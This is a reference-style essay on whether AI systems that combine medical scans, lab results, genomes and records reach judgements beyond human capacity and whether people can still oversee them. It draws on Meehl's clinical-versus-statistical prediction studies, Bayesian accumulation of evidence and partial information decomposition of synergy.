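# Whether AI systems that combine many kinds of data can reach judgements beyond human capacity, and whether people can still oversee them

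## The argument, and four meanings of "beyond human capacity"

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can combine medical scans, laboratory measurements, genetic sequences, sensor readings and written text to reach a single conclusion. Some of these conclusions may be beyond what any person could have reached from the same data. If so, it is not obvious how the people who must act on them could tell good conclusions from bad ones.

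The plainest example is medical. Suppose a patient has a small shadow on a lung scan, and the hospital also has their blood results, sequenced genome and twenty years of notes from several clinics. An AI system reads all of it and reports that the shadow is an early cancer, likely to spread within a year. No single item in the file is enough to confirm this. The scan is ambiguous, the blood results are slightly off, and the notes contain nothing worse than a cough. The doctor has to decide whether to operate.

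The file consists of *heterogeneous data*, which differ in kind and so share no common scale or format. A scan is a grid of brightness values, a blood result is a number with a unit, a genome is a very long string of letters and a clinic note is prose. Li, Tian and Su (2026), in *Saga*, describe records, images and tissue samples as capturing one disease at different times and on different scales. Their model of the course of cancer, which draws on 461,370 patients at 112 centres, has to distinguish a scan that was never taken from one that showed nothing.

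*Integration* means combining several sources of data into one conclusion, whether by a person, a formula or an AI system. An AI system can do this by first turning every source into the same kind of object. *Foundation model embeddings for multimodal oncology data integration* (Menon, Mahajan and Powell, 2026) describes one such object, the embedding, which is a list of numbers that summarises an image, a text or a molecular profile. In Saga, one component extracts features from a scan and a second converts them into the format the model already uses for diagnoses, laboratory values and text. Each item also includes its type, the patient's age and a time gap. The model then compresses the whole history into a single internal state and computes its predictions from that.

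Systems of roughly this kind exist. In *A multimodal and temporal foundation model for virtual patient representations*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) built a model named Apollo from 25 billion records of 7.2 million patients in one American hospital system. The records cover 28 kinds of medical data and more than three decades, and the tests included predicting new diseases up to five years ahead. Genomes are scarcer. Of the 1.67 million patients whose data Tempus used to build *oFM*, a commercial cancer model, about 385,000 have DNA profiles. Genomes are also awkward to add because current health-record models encode data inflexibly, according to *Integrating Genomics into Multimodal EHR Foundation Models* (2025). In routine cancer care, Menon and colleagues report, records, scans, tissue images and molecular profiles mostly sit in separate departmental systems. The imagined case is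 therefore ahead of ordinary practice, but not far ahead of research.

What the system reports about the shadow is a *judgement*, meaning a conclusion that goes beyond what any rule or single piece of evidence settles, such as a diagnosis or a forecast. Some would object to using that word for an AI system's output. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, match human judgement only in linguistic form and lack, among other things, experience, a grasp of causes and the ability to monitor their own thinking. That objection is about how a conclusion is reached, whereas the definition used here depends only on the kind of conclusion, so a doctor, a formula and an AI system can all make judgements and their scores can be compared. The objection also fits a chatbot better than it fits Saga, whose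 predictions Li and colleagues compared with what later happened to the patients. But the paper also warns that people can come to feel a system's outputs are reliable sooner than its performance justifies, and this does apply to Saga, because the people who feel that way are the ones in charge of the system.

*Oversight* is people's ability to detect wrong conclusions and to stop or correct actions based on them. The *overseer* is whoever is responsible for this, such as the treating doctor, a hospital committee or a regulator. A doctor who can cancel an operation but cannot tell whether the patient needs it has only the second part of oversight.

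### Four senses of "beyond"

A conclusion can be beyond human capacity in four ways. It is beyond people in *volume* when a person could take each step towards it, but nobody has the time to take them all. It is beyond them in *reproduction* when nobody would reach it independently from the same data, in *checking* when nobody can find out by any means whether it is right, and in *understanding* when nobody can follow why it is right, even knowing that it is.

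Volume is the easiest of these to understand, and it is very common. Any doctor could read any page of a patient's record, but reading all of it can take hours. Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024), in *Call me Dr Ishmael*, measured how much text is already in the record when a patient arrives at an emergency department. The median, as given in *Correction to: Call me Dr Ishmael* (2024), was 58,662 words, and for a quarter of visits it was above 162,775. At 250 words a minute, the median record takes almost four hours to read, and one of 162,775 words takes almost eleven.

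Long multiplication is an example of volume alone. Multiplying two thousand-digit numbers by the school method takes about a million single-digit products, or about seven working weeks at one a second. Yet a child can understand every step, and an old, quick test called casting out nines can check the answer. The checker finds the remainder when each number is divided by nine, multiplies the two remainders, and sees whether the product leaves the same remainder as the answer does. For 347 × 286 = 99,242, the remainders are 5 and 7, their product is 35, and both 35 and 99,242 leave 8. The test misses some errors (about one in nine, if errors fall at random), but even with thousand-digit numbers it takes only about an hour of adding digits.

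A chess engine can play a move that no grandmaster at the board would have chosen and that grandmasters may be unable to explain afterwards. Such a move is beyond their capacity to reproduce and, for the time being, to understand, but they can still check it. Although one win proves little about one move, players can use other engines to attack the resulting position, and a few thousand games show how far to trust the engine in general.

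"For the time being" matters because people can come to understand something later. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports on AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to imitate. The researchers found features in its play that human games do not contain, extracted some of them as concepts, and gave four of the world's top grandmasters examples to study. All four then did better than before. But four players is a small group, and the researchers had kept only concepts that they could first teach to another AI system, so the result does not cover anything in AlphaZero's play that is hard to teach.

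A population forecast for 2050 is the reverse of the chess case. An analyst uses a spreadsheet to project a country's population from today's birth and death rates. Anyone can follow the calculation and repeat it in an afternoon, but they can't yet check whether the forecast is right.

The patient's case exceeds the doctor's capacity in volume, probably in reproduction, and in understanding to a degree that is hard to state. Zhang and colleagues report that Apollo's predictions line up with biological markers that clinicians can interpret, so a model of this kind need not be completely opaque. A surgeon can check whether the shadow is a cancer by taking a biopsy, which provides a *ground truth*, the correct answer against which a conclusion can be scored. It is harder to check whether the cancer would have spread within a year. If the doctor operates and nothing spreads, the operation may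 have worked or the prediction may have been wrong, and no one can tell which from this one patient's history.

Li and colleagues tested Saga in two ways that are easy to confuse. They compared predictions with follow-up records, which provide the ground truth, and they asked two physicians, each with more than ten years of experience, to rate invented disease courses for plausibility. Plausibility ratings measure agreement with what experienced doctors expect, so a correct conclusion beyond those doctors' capacity might well be rated implausible.

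Secrecy alone does not put a system beyond human capacity in any of the four senses. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) discusses COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Defendants cannot inspect it because its maker treats it as a trade secret, but it is a simple statistical model that predicts barely better than untrained volunteers. A court order to disclose it would solve most of the problem, but disclosure does not help a doctor who already has a patient's whole file and cannot combine the information in it.

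### Which people, and by when

"People cannot do it" also depends on which people. The weakest standard is one person working alone. A stronger one is a team with ordinary software, meaning programs like spreadsheets and search tools whose steps the team chose and can inspect. The strongest is humanity with unlimited time.

One busy person could not manage the thousand-digit multiplication, but thirty-five people could do it in a working day, and a laptop does it in no noticeable time. Apollo's records are a harder case. One person reading 25 billion of them at one a second, without sleeping, would take about 790 years. A thousand people reading eight hours a day would take about two years and five months, but each would have seen only a thousandth of the records, and nobody would have combined them. Dividing the reading also divides the work of combining the records only if readers can summarise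 their shares briefly enough to pass on without losing what mattered, and whether they can depends on the problem.

Philosophers tend to use the third standard, but Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, gives good reasons for distrusting it. Replying to the claim that people could in principle work out any computer simulation by hand, Humphreys calls this a fantasy, because what counts in science is what people can do in practice. A weather prediction has to arrive before the weather it predicts, and the patient needs an answer this month. A post on the blog Crooked Timber goes further, arguing that the value of the result has to be weighed against the expense of following the steps in time to be of use. For oversight, then, the standard that matters is usually the middle one with a deadline, which is what a competent team with ordinary tools can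 do before the decision is due.

### The argument

The worry about oversight can now be stated as an argument. The reconstruction is original to this reference, though its parts come from an older debate.

1. There are true conclusions that one can reach only by combining more data, of more kinds, than people can combine.
2. AI systems can reach some of them.
3. What people cannot reproduce, they cannot check.
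4. Oversight of a conclusion requires being able to check it.

Therefore people cannot oversee these conclusions.

The first two premises imply that AI systems reach some conclusions that people cannot reproduce. The third adds that people cannot check conclusions they cannot reproduce, and the fourth that oversight fails when people cannot check. The argument appears to be valid, but only if "people" and "cannot" keep the same meaning throughout. Premise 1 is easy to grant for one tired doctor with four hours of notes to read. But that doctor's colleagues, with a search tool and a week, may be able to reproduce the conclusion, in which case premise 3 does not apply to them. Anyone who wants to extend the argument's conclusion to a whole hospital or a regulator has to defend premise 1 at that level too.

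The argument is about true conclusions, but an overseer needs to catch false ones. The same system produces both, and if nobody can check either, a false conclusion of this type looks just like a true one. In practice, then, nobody can catch some of the system's errors. The argument doesn't establish how many such errors there are or how serious they are. It also doesn't apply to everything an AI system produces, since much of that is easy to reproduce.

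None of the four premises involves understanding, although popular statements of the worry usually rest on it. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) warns that institutions have begun to delegate judgement to systems "whose reasoning they cannot fully examine", in fields from military logistics to financial risk. The warning may be right, but the conclusion that nobody can oversee the result depends on a further premise, that checking requires understanding. The chess engine counts against that premise, and so does ordinary working life. Human minds are often opaque to one another too, as noted in the post on Crooked Timber, yet hospitals still supervise surgeons.

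### Ancestry

The first half of the argument derives from Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science who wrote about computer simulation well before present AI systems existed. According to the publisher's summary, the thesis of Humphreys's 2004 book *Extending Ourselves* is that human abilities "are no longer the ultimate standard of epistemological correctness". Thagard's review of the book explains that the model for this was the scientific instrument. A computer extends calculation much as a telescope extends the senses. Humphreys sounds less comfortable in the 2009 paper, which refers to "superior, non-human, epistemic authorities" and an "anthropocentric predicament", the problem of how people are to understand and evaluate methods that go beyond their own abilities. The paper also defines epistemic opacity. Roughly, a process is opaque if its users cannot know all of its relevant steps.

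Humphreys therefore supplies something close to premises 1 and 2 for simulations, but he poses the issue in premise 3 as an open problem, not a settled one. The comparison with instruments even counts against premise 3, because astronomers do not check a telescope by trying to see the same moons with the naked eye.

David Weinberger applied the theme to machine learning, in which a computer derives its own model from examples, in a 2017 essay called *Our Machines Now Have Knowledge We'll Never Understand*. Weinberger's *Alien knowledge* (2017), the blog post that announced the essay, claims that machine learning is in some situations more accurate than people and gets there by "thinking" in ways they cannot follow. Weinberger writes in the essay that "Knowing the world may require giving up on understanding it." Clark (2017), in a summary of the essay, quotes the reasoning behind this claim.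 Since Plato, philosophers have held that knowing something requires being able to justify it. If the justification now lies in a model too complex for any human mind, then either knowledge no longer needs a justification that people can grasp, or people must forgo some of what they could learn from the machines. Weinberger compares the second course with the way courts exclude illegally gathered police evidence even when it is true.

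Weinberger's essay does not support the whole argument. It is about understanding, and Weinberger shows little concern about checking. He counts the victories of AlphaGo, a program that beat leading players at the board game Go, as good evidence that the program's output is knowledge. So a reader can accept everything in the essay and still reject premise 3.

### What each premise needs

Premise 1 makes a claim about people and a claim about the world. The first is that people reach a limit when they combine evidence. The next section, "How well people combine many pieces of evidence", covers where experiments have found that limit. The second is that some truths can be found only by combining different kinds of data. If the scan alone held nearly all the information about the shadow, the doctor would need a better radiologist and would have little use for the genome. "What is gained by combining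 different kinds of data" covers this second claim.

Premise 2 has to be judged by results. The evidence for it is in "Where machine integration already outperforms experts". The evidence that limits it is in "Where more data and more kinds of data have not helped", and some of that evidence also bears on premise 1.

The argument depends most on premise 3, which is false as a universal claim because the busy person in the multiplication example cannot reproduce the product but can test it in an hour. Its defenders have to narrow it to judgements, which have no check like casting out nines. Even then, a biopsy looks like a counterexample because it can test a diagnosis without reproducing the reasoning behind it, but biopsies are not always available, and some judgements have no comparable test. The possible checks are discussed in "Whether a conclusion can be checked without being reproduced".

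Rost explicitly defends premise 4, writing that "Oversight assumes the overseer can evaluate what they oversee", and rated six existing arrangements for governing AI with that in mind. According to Rost, a widening gap in ability does the most harm where overseers have to follow the reasoning under review, and less where they need only intervene from outside, for instance by shutting a system down. These are one analyst's ratings of six cases, and Rost says that they cannot separate the effect of capable systems from that of weak institutions. The companion paper, *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), allows that overseers could get round the premise by judging a system by its results. That requires people who can assess the system's *track record*, its scored results on past cases with known answers, and who have a credible idea of how things would have gone without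 it. The second requirement is harder to meet for the patient with the shadow, because a single history cannot show what would have happened otherwise, though a large enough group of similar patients might. "Whether an opaque but reliable system deserves belief" covers how much a good track record entitles anyone to conclude about the case in hand, and "What happens when people are asked to oversee such conclusions" covers how overseers behave in practice.

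## How well people combine many pieces of evidence

Premise 1 assumes that people can combine only a limited amount of evidence. Psychologists have looked for this limit by making a problem steadily more complicated until people could no longer solve it, and by comparing experts' predictions with those of simple formulas. Both methods showed that people are poor at combining evidence in their heads, but the results suggest different reasons.

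### Variables that have to be considered together

Halford and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, asked thirty academics to interpret bar graphs of statistical interactions. Two variables interact when the effect of one depends on the other. For example, if people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and this preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate, there is a two-way interaction between freshness and flavour. If the difference in the strength of the preference is larger for iced cakes than for plain ones, the interaction is three-way. A two-way interaction is a difference between differences, (a − b) − (c − d), where each letter is the height of a bar. A three-way interaction is one such expression minus another, which takes eight bars. Each further variable doubles the number of bars, so a five-way interaction takes thirty-two.

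Participants had to complete a written description so that it matched the graph. Their accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and on five-way interactions they did no better than chance. One comment from the four-way stage was "Everything fell apart and I had to go back" (University of Queensland, 2005). A four-way graph has more bars to read, so the researchers compared one four-way problem with two three-way problems, which together had as many bars and about as much text. The amount of reading therefore doesn't explain the drop between three-way and four-way interactions.

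Outside the laboratory, people get around such limits by grouping things. Boing Boing's *How many variables can humans process?* (2005) gives the example of a baker, who thinks of adding all the eggs rather than each egg. Halford and colleagues chose interactions between variables because these are hard to group. Someone who studies only the iced cakes can't learn how icing changes the pattern, so people have to keep all the variables in mind at once, and the researchers could count them.

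The same choice limits how far the result applies to doctors, because experts learn to see several symptoms as one syndrome and can write things down. On paper even a five-way interaction is easy to work out, by adding sixteen of the bars and subtracting the other sixteen. A doctor can also use more than four facts if each finding raises or lowers a patient's risk by an amount that doesn't depend on the others, because the doctor can then take the findings one at a time and keep a running total.

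Halford's warnings about overload are more relevant to oversight. In 2005, Halford said that a worker with too many variables to consider may switch to a simplified version of the task that leaves some of them out. An earlier statement from the University of Queensland (1998) reported Halford's observation that people often recognise overload only afterwards. An overloaded overseer could therefore be confident of having weighed everything, despite having left some variables out.

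### Experts against formulas

Experts seldom keep a running total of the evidence better than a simple formula does, and they often do it worse. The psychologist Paul Meehl drew attention to this in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compares two ways of getting from facts to a prediction. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) defines both. In the clinical method, a person thinks the evidence over informally, perhaps with colleagues. In *mechanical combination*, a fixed procedure such as an equation or a table turns the evidence into a prediction, so the same facts always give the same answer. "Clinical" here covers parole boards and loan officers as well as doctors. The methods differ only in how they combine evidence, so a formula can include a nurse's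 remark that a patient seems withdrawn, and a doctor can interpret precise test scores informally.

The earliest comparison that Grove and Meehl know of dates from 1928. For each of 3,000 offenders in Illinois, the sociologist Ernest Burgess counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and type of offence, were favourable. Recht (2025) reports in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that only one of the 68 men with at least sixteen favourable factors offended again, against 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Prison psychiatrists predicted success on parole about as well as the count did, but they were worse overall at predicting failure and left many cases undecided.

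Experts can have more information than a simple formula and still predict no better. In a 1943 study that Grove and Meehl describe, college counsellors predicted new students' grades after reading test results, a personality inventory and an eight-page form, and then interviewing each student. An equation that used only school grades and an aptitude score did about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men.

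Grove and colleagues later gathered every such comparison they could find about health or human behaviour, 136 studies in all. They counted a study as favouring one method if the gap was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% of predictions correct. Mechanical combination was favoured in 64 studies, the experts in 8, and neither in the other 64. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, the full analysis published in 2000, reported an average advantage of about 10% for mechanical methods, with a substantial advantage in 33 to 47% of studies, depending on how the analysis was done.

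About half the studies were ties, so it is an exaggeration to say that formulas always beat experts. But the experts had extra information in most of the studies, and the formula never had more than they did, so a tie is less to their credit than it looks. Experience and professional training made little difference. Grove and Meehl looked for a common feature in the eight studies in which experts did better, hoping to identify a field where experts excel, but found none. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) later looked only at work and education. It found that mechanical combination improved the prediction of job performance by more than 50%, even though the experts in the comparison knew the jobs and organisations in question.

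Recht argues that the terms of Meehl's comparisons make statistical rules win almost by definition. The comparisons require a question with few possible answers, facts that a machine can read and a score averaged over many cases. For example, if 100 people have identical files and 30 of them will reoffend, a forecaster who has only the files must give all of them the same probability of reoffending, p. The Brier score, a common scoring rule, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for a person who reoffends and 0 for one who does not. The average penalty is then 0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p², which is smallest when p is 0.3, the group's rate of reoffending.

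The proof is correct, but it only identifies the best forecast. Somebody still has to find out the rate, which is hard with detailed files because few people's files are identical. Grove and Meehl point out that ten yes-or-no facts divide people into 1,024 groups, and twenty would make more than a million. Recht adds that the rates go out of date as populations change. Nobody could have deduced from the proof that a crude count of 21 factors would match experienced psychiatrists.

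Recht also objects to the averaging itself, because the person affected by a decision cares about one case. Grove and Meehl answer that a prisoner forced to play Russian roulette once would choose a revolver holding one bullet over one holding five, although there is no series of games to average over. Their answer seems right about prediction, but whether better predictions lead to better decisions is a separate question. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) argues that the superior accuracy of statistical prediction does not by itself show that doctors should follow guidelines instead of their own judgement.

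### Good observers who combine badly

Experts can identify useful evidence yet fail to combine it well, as a 1972 study by the psychologist Hillel Einhorn showed. Pathologists examined biopsy slides from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then incurable. They rated each slide on nine features they considered relevant, then rated overall severity. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports that the overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived. But a formula that combined the pathologists' ratings of the separate features did predict survival, although *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes the relation as modest.

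Dawes concludes that "People are bad at integrating information from diverse and incomparable sources", which nearly describes heterogeneous data. He gives the example of two applicants to graduate school, one with a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, the other with 680 and 3.7. To compare them, a judge needs to know how widely each measure varies among applicants and how well it predicts success, and most judges know neither. Weighing a scan against a genome is unlikely to be easier than weighing these two numbers.

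Even a crude formula can outperform human judgement. At the University of Oregon, Dawes compared ways of predicting how highly the faculty would later rate its graduate students. The admissions committee's own ratings correlated 0.19 with the later ratings, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A formula that combined three measures using statistically fitted weights reached 0.38. When Dawes put the same measures on a common scale and weighted them equally, the correlation was 0.48. The committee's figure rests on only 23 students, so the exact gap means little, but Dawes reports similar results elsewhere. One formula for marital happiness subtracted the rate of arguments from the rate of lovemaking.

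Such a formula still depends on someone who knows what to put in it. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, points out that Dawes could have tried to predict marital happiness from rainfall in Nigeria. Choosing the variables takes expertise, and so does knowing whether each one raises or lowers the forecast. Dana and Thomas (2006), in *In defense of clinical judgment … and mechanical prediction*, tested this division of labour directly. Prediction models built only from clinicians' speculations performed well against statistical ones, but people's overall predictions were less accurate than a mechanical combination of their smaller judgements.

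### Why the combining goes wrong

One cause is inconsistency. Lewis Goldberg, another psychologist, studied 29 clinicians who used personality-test profiles to tell psychosis from neurosis. He fitted an equation to each clinician's ratings, without using the correct diagnoses, but the equation was usually more accurate than the clinician. Dawes reports that this was true in 26 of the 29 cases, while Grove and Meehl say it was true in all of them. The usual explanation is that the equation applies the clinician's policy more consistently than the clinician does. The effect is small, but researchers have found it in fifteen studies.

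Kuncel and colleagues also blame people's attention to whatever stands out. The Pennsylvania parole interviews that Dawes and colleagues describe fit this explanation but don't prove it. Interviewers met each prisoner and rated the risk of future crime, among other things, but none of their ratings had a correlation above 0.06 with what happened on parole. Three facts from the prisoner's record, which the interviewers also had, together had a correlation of 0.22. That is still a weak prediction, because most of what decides whether someone reoffends was in neither the record nor the interview.

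Lack of feedback may be a third reason people combine evidence poorly. Dawes and colleagues note that few clinical psychologists find out years later whether their diagnoses were right, and those who do may misremember what they predicted. But better feedback may not help much. Goldberg told judges whether they were right immediately after each of 861 trials, and the judges still fell well short of a simple formula's accuracy.

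None of these causes is the limit that Halford and colleagues measured. If experts lost mainly because they could not handle interactions, formulas that include interactions should do much better than formulas that only add. Grove and Meehl found that the two kinds of formula differed by about two percentage points in correct predictions, after setting aside one unusually large study. In most of these tasks, then, the experts lost to formulas that did little more than add. Meehl compared the task to working out a supermarket bill, which nobody does by looking at the heap of shopping.

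Other experiments have found that people judge well by quick rules of thumb in everyday conditions, so it is odd that they are so bad at combining many pieces of evidence. The statistician Cosma Shalizi discusses this conflict in the notebook entry *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004) but does not settle it. One suggestion in the entry is that intuition may be about as accurate as a brain can be with little time and information. That would excuse the experts, but an overseer with a deadline could still judge more accurately with a formula, which is also faster.

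### The broken leg

Meehl also gave the best-known reason for sometimes ignoring a formula. Suppose a formula puts the probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday night at 0.84. A researcher then learns that the professor is immobilised in a hip cast with a broken leg. The formula does not account for hip casts because they are so rare, so the researcher should disregard its prediction. Such facts may be common as a group even if each is rare, so an expert who notices them could have an advantage over any formula.

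Grove and Meehl use simple arithmetic to argue that experts are usually wrong when they disagree with a formula. Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and gets 700 right, and an expert disagrees with it in 100 cases. They get the same number right in the other 900 cases, and exactly one of them is right in each disagreement. An expert who is right in 55 of the disagreements therefore gets 710 predictions right overall, while one who is right in 45 gets 690. In studies comparing the two, experts hardly ever get more right than the formula, so they must usually be wrong when they disagree with it.

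This is a good argument against experts' disagreements with the formula taken together, but not against every kind of disagreement. Grove and Meehl concede that some come from a fact like the broken leg and others from inconsistency. Suppose that 20 of the 100 disagreements in the example come from such facts, with the expert right in 15, and the other 80 come from inconsistency, with the expert right in 30. The expert is still right in only 45 overall, fewer than the formula. But in the first group, a rule against ever overriding the formula would give up 15 correct judgements to avoid 5 mistakes. In 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that separated the two kinds. They advised overriding a formula rarely and only on very clear grounds. Such grounds would include a hip cast, which is easy to see and certain in its effect, but not a parole board's sense that a prisoner has changed.

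There is some indirect evidence. Kuncel and colleagues report that whatever experts' judgements contain beyond a weighted sum of the cues adds almost nothing to accuracy. That counts against frequent broken legs, though not in experiments where the judges saw only the coded cues and had no chance to notice anything else. Dawes and colleagues describe a few studies in which people saw a formula's answer and could change it, and they did worse than the formula alone. In one, researchers told people a rule that picked baseball's most valuable player 70% of the time. Those who knew more about baseball followed it less and got fewer right. (Trials of people working with AI systems are in "What happens when people are asked to oversee such conclusions".)

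The best evidence on the other side comes from medicine. In one study, a critical-care doctor who had examined the patients predicted their outcomes better than a scoring system called APACHE-II. Dawes and colleagues suspect that the doctor noticed things at the bedside that the system did not include. A later version, APACHE-III, did better than doctors at predicting which patients would survive to leave hospital. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) makes the general point that where people have information missing from an algorithm's data, a more sophisticated algorithm may be no substitute for them.

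In the broken leg example, then, the expert's advantage is knowing a fact the formula lacks, and experts can have that advantage while still being poor at combining evidence. Once someone has recorded the fact, a formula can use it too. The doctor of the patient with the lung shadow might learn in conversation that the patient had pneumonia abroad last month, which could explain the shadow but was not in any clinic's records. The doctor should not trust an AI system's conclusion until the system has taken the pneumonia into account, however well it combines the other evidence.

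### Losing to a formula that anyone can read

People had trouble combining evidence long before modern AI. The human half of premise 1 is well supported for one person working unaided, but less so for a team with ordinary tools, because a formula is an ordinary tool. A parole board that uses Burgess's count is a group of people successfully combining 21 facts. In these studies, people's errors in combining evidence could usually be fixed with arithmetic that a clerk could do.

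The same history counts against premise 3. Any member of the board can read the list of factors, ask why one of them is there and recount the score. Recounting only checks the arithmetic, but the board can also look up how earlier prisoners with the same score behaved after release. The psychiatrists whose predictions were less accurate than the score could have done both checks without getting better at predicting crime.

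## What is gained by combining different kinds of data

Most of the formulas that outperformed experts did little more than add up the evidence. Adding up evidence can justify a conclusion that no single piece supports, because many weak cues can be strong together (*accumulation*). Two sources can also together provide information that neither provides alone (*synergy*), and facts recorded in different places can together imply something that nobody has noticed (*connection*). All three support the second half of premise 1, that there are truths people can find only by combining data. They differ in how hard it is for people to combine the data themselves.

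### Accumulation

Bayes' rule gives the effect that a piece of evidence should have on the probability of a claim. It is easiest to use with odds. If 1 patient in 100 has a disease, the odds are 1 to 99. The strength of a piece of evidence is its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is then a single multiplication:

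new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose that 1% of patients with a lung shadow like the one in the earlier example have cancer, and that the patient's file contains twelve cues, such as a slightly raised blood value or a little weight loss. Each cue is twice as common among patients with cancer as among the others, so its likelihood ratio is 2. One cue raises the odds of cancer from 1 to 99 to 2 to 99, a probability of about 2%, which is too low to justify surgery. But if the cues are independent, each additional cue doubles the odds again. The probability is 39% after six cues and about 98% after all twelve, when the odds are 4,096 to 99.

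Cues are "independent" here if, among patients with cancer, the presence of one does not make another more or less likely, and the same is true among patients without cancer. Independent cues can still tend to occur together in the whole population, because cancer makes all of them more common.

The twelve cues might instead be four facts, each recorded three times. For example, one clinic noted the weight loss, a second copied the note, and the patient reported it again on a questionnaire. The copies add no information, so their likelihood ratio is 1. The odds rise only 16-fold, to 16 to 99, and the probability is about 14%. Someone who inspects the cues one by one sees twelve entries in both cases, each twice as common in people with cancer. The probability is 14% rather than 98% only because the entries depend on one another.

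Different sources of evidence often partly overlap. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, Montgomery and Tavakkoli (2026), in *BioSync*, give the standard arithmetic for combining wearable sensors that all measure one bodily state. If the sensors' errors are independent, the best estimate gives more weight to the more precise sensors and is more precise than any single sensor. With four equally good sensors, the variance of the error (its average squared size) falls to a quarter of that of one sensor. But a loose wristband could disturb the heart and movement readings together, which would make their errors correlated. If each pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5, four equally good sensors would reduce the variance only to 62.5% of that of one sensor, and no number of sensors could bring it below half.

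Halford's limit does not apply here, because anyone can double a number twelve times. The hard part is judging which cues depend on each other, since twelve cues make 66 pairs. A statistical model has an advantage because it can learn from past patients how often the cues occur together, and give less weight to those that repeat each other. It can be wrong if the pattern of repetition changes, for example because new software makes notes easier to copy. An overseer who doubts the 98% can therefore usefully check where each entry came from, without redoing the calculation.

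### Synergy

*The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates synergy with an encrypted letter and a second letter that explains how to decrypt it. Neither letter alone reveals anything about the message. If both letters contained the same unencrypted message, the second would be redundant.

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to measure the difference. Information theory measures information in bits, and one bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. Their method, partial information decomposition, divides the information that two sources give about an outcome into four parts:

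total = redundancy + unique to source 1 + unique to source 2 + synergy

*Redundant* information about an outcome is what either of two sources would provide by itself, and *unique* information is what only one of them provides. *Synergy* is information about the outcome that is available only when the two sources are combined.

The clearest example of pure synergy is a rule called exclusive-or. Suppose one marker shows up on a scan and another in the blood. Each occurs in half of all patients, independently of the other. Patients respond to a certain drug if they have exactly one of the two markers.

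| Marker on scan | Marker in blood | Responds to drug |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No |

Half of the patients with the scan marker respond, and so do half of those without it. The scan alone therefore provides 0 bits of information about the response, and the same is true of the blood test. Together, the two results determine the response, so they provide 1 bit, all of it synergy. A radiologist and a blood specialist who each studied their own marker in thousands of patients would correctly report that it does not predict the response. Exchanging these reports would not help them. They would have to put each patient's two results side by side, and then a simple count would reveal the rule.

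Synergy of this kind is hard to find because examining either source alone doesn't show that it is worth pairing with the other. A hundred measurements make 4,950 pairs, 161,700 groups of three and almost four million groups of four. A computer can test them all, but in a small study many of them will, by chance, seem to predict the outcome.

People handle some synergy well. A high level of parathyroid hormone is a normal response to low calcium in the blood, but if calcium is high it suggests a diseased gland, and doctors learn to read the two results together. A familiar example outside medicine is sarcasm, which Yang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Decomposition for Multimodal Interaction Learning*, illustrate with a positive facial expression and a negative tone of voice. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Fusion Interactions*, measured such effects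 by showing some people only one source, such as a video without its sound, others only the second source, and others both. If people who have both sources reach an answer that people with only one do not, the answer depended on the combination. So two specialists who work apart can miss something that is easy to see for one person who has both sources and knows what the combination means.

### Disputes about measuring synergy

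The exclusive-or rule is an extreme case, and the information is harder to divide up in mixed cases. Suppose patients respond only if they have both markers. Each source alone then provides 0.31 bits, and the two together provide 0.81. *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the decomposition has four unknown parts but only three equations, one for the total and one for each source. If all the information each source provides alone is redundant, synergy is 0.5 bits. If none of it is, synergy is only 0.19. *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) brought the method to AI models with several kinds of input. Its definition gives 0.5, but that figure depends on a choice about what counts as redundant.

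Researchers have not agreed on that choice, and Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches. One objection to Williams and Beer's own measure is that, when an outcome simply records the results of two independent coin tosses, it treats one bit of information as shared between them. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) proves that no measure can have all three of these naturally desirable properties: no part of the information is ever negative, relabelling the data changes nothing, and the information about a two-part outcome can be added up one part at a time.

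Dividing information into parts gets harder as sources are added. Two sources give four parts, three give 18 and four give 166. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) shows that with three or more sources, two systems can have identical values for every part and still differ in total information. A hospital file has many more than three sources, so a claim that an exact percentage of its value is synergy deserves suspicion.

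The dispute does not affect the exclusive-or example. Each source alone provides no information, so the redundant and unique parts must both be zero, unless the measure allows negative parts, as some do. The example shows that some truths can be learned only by combining sources. How often this happens in medicine is an empirical question, and the measured results are in "Where machine integration already outperforms experts".

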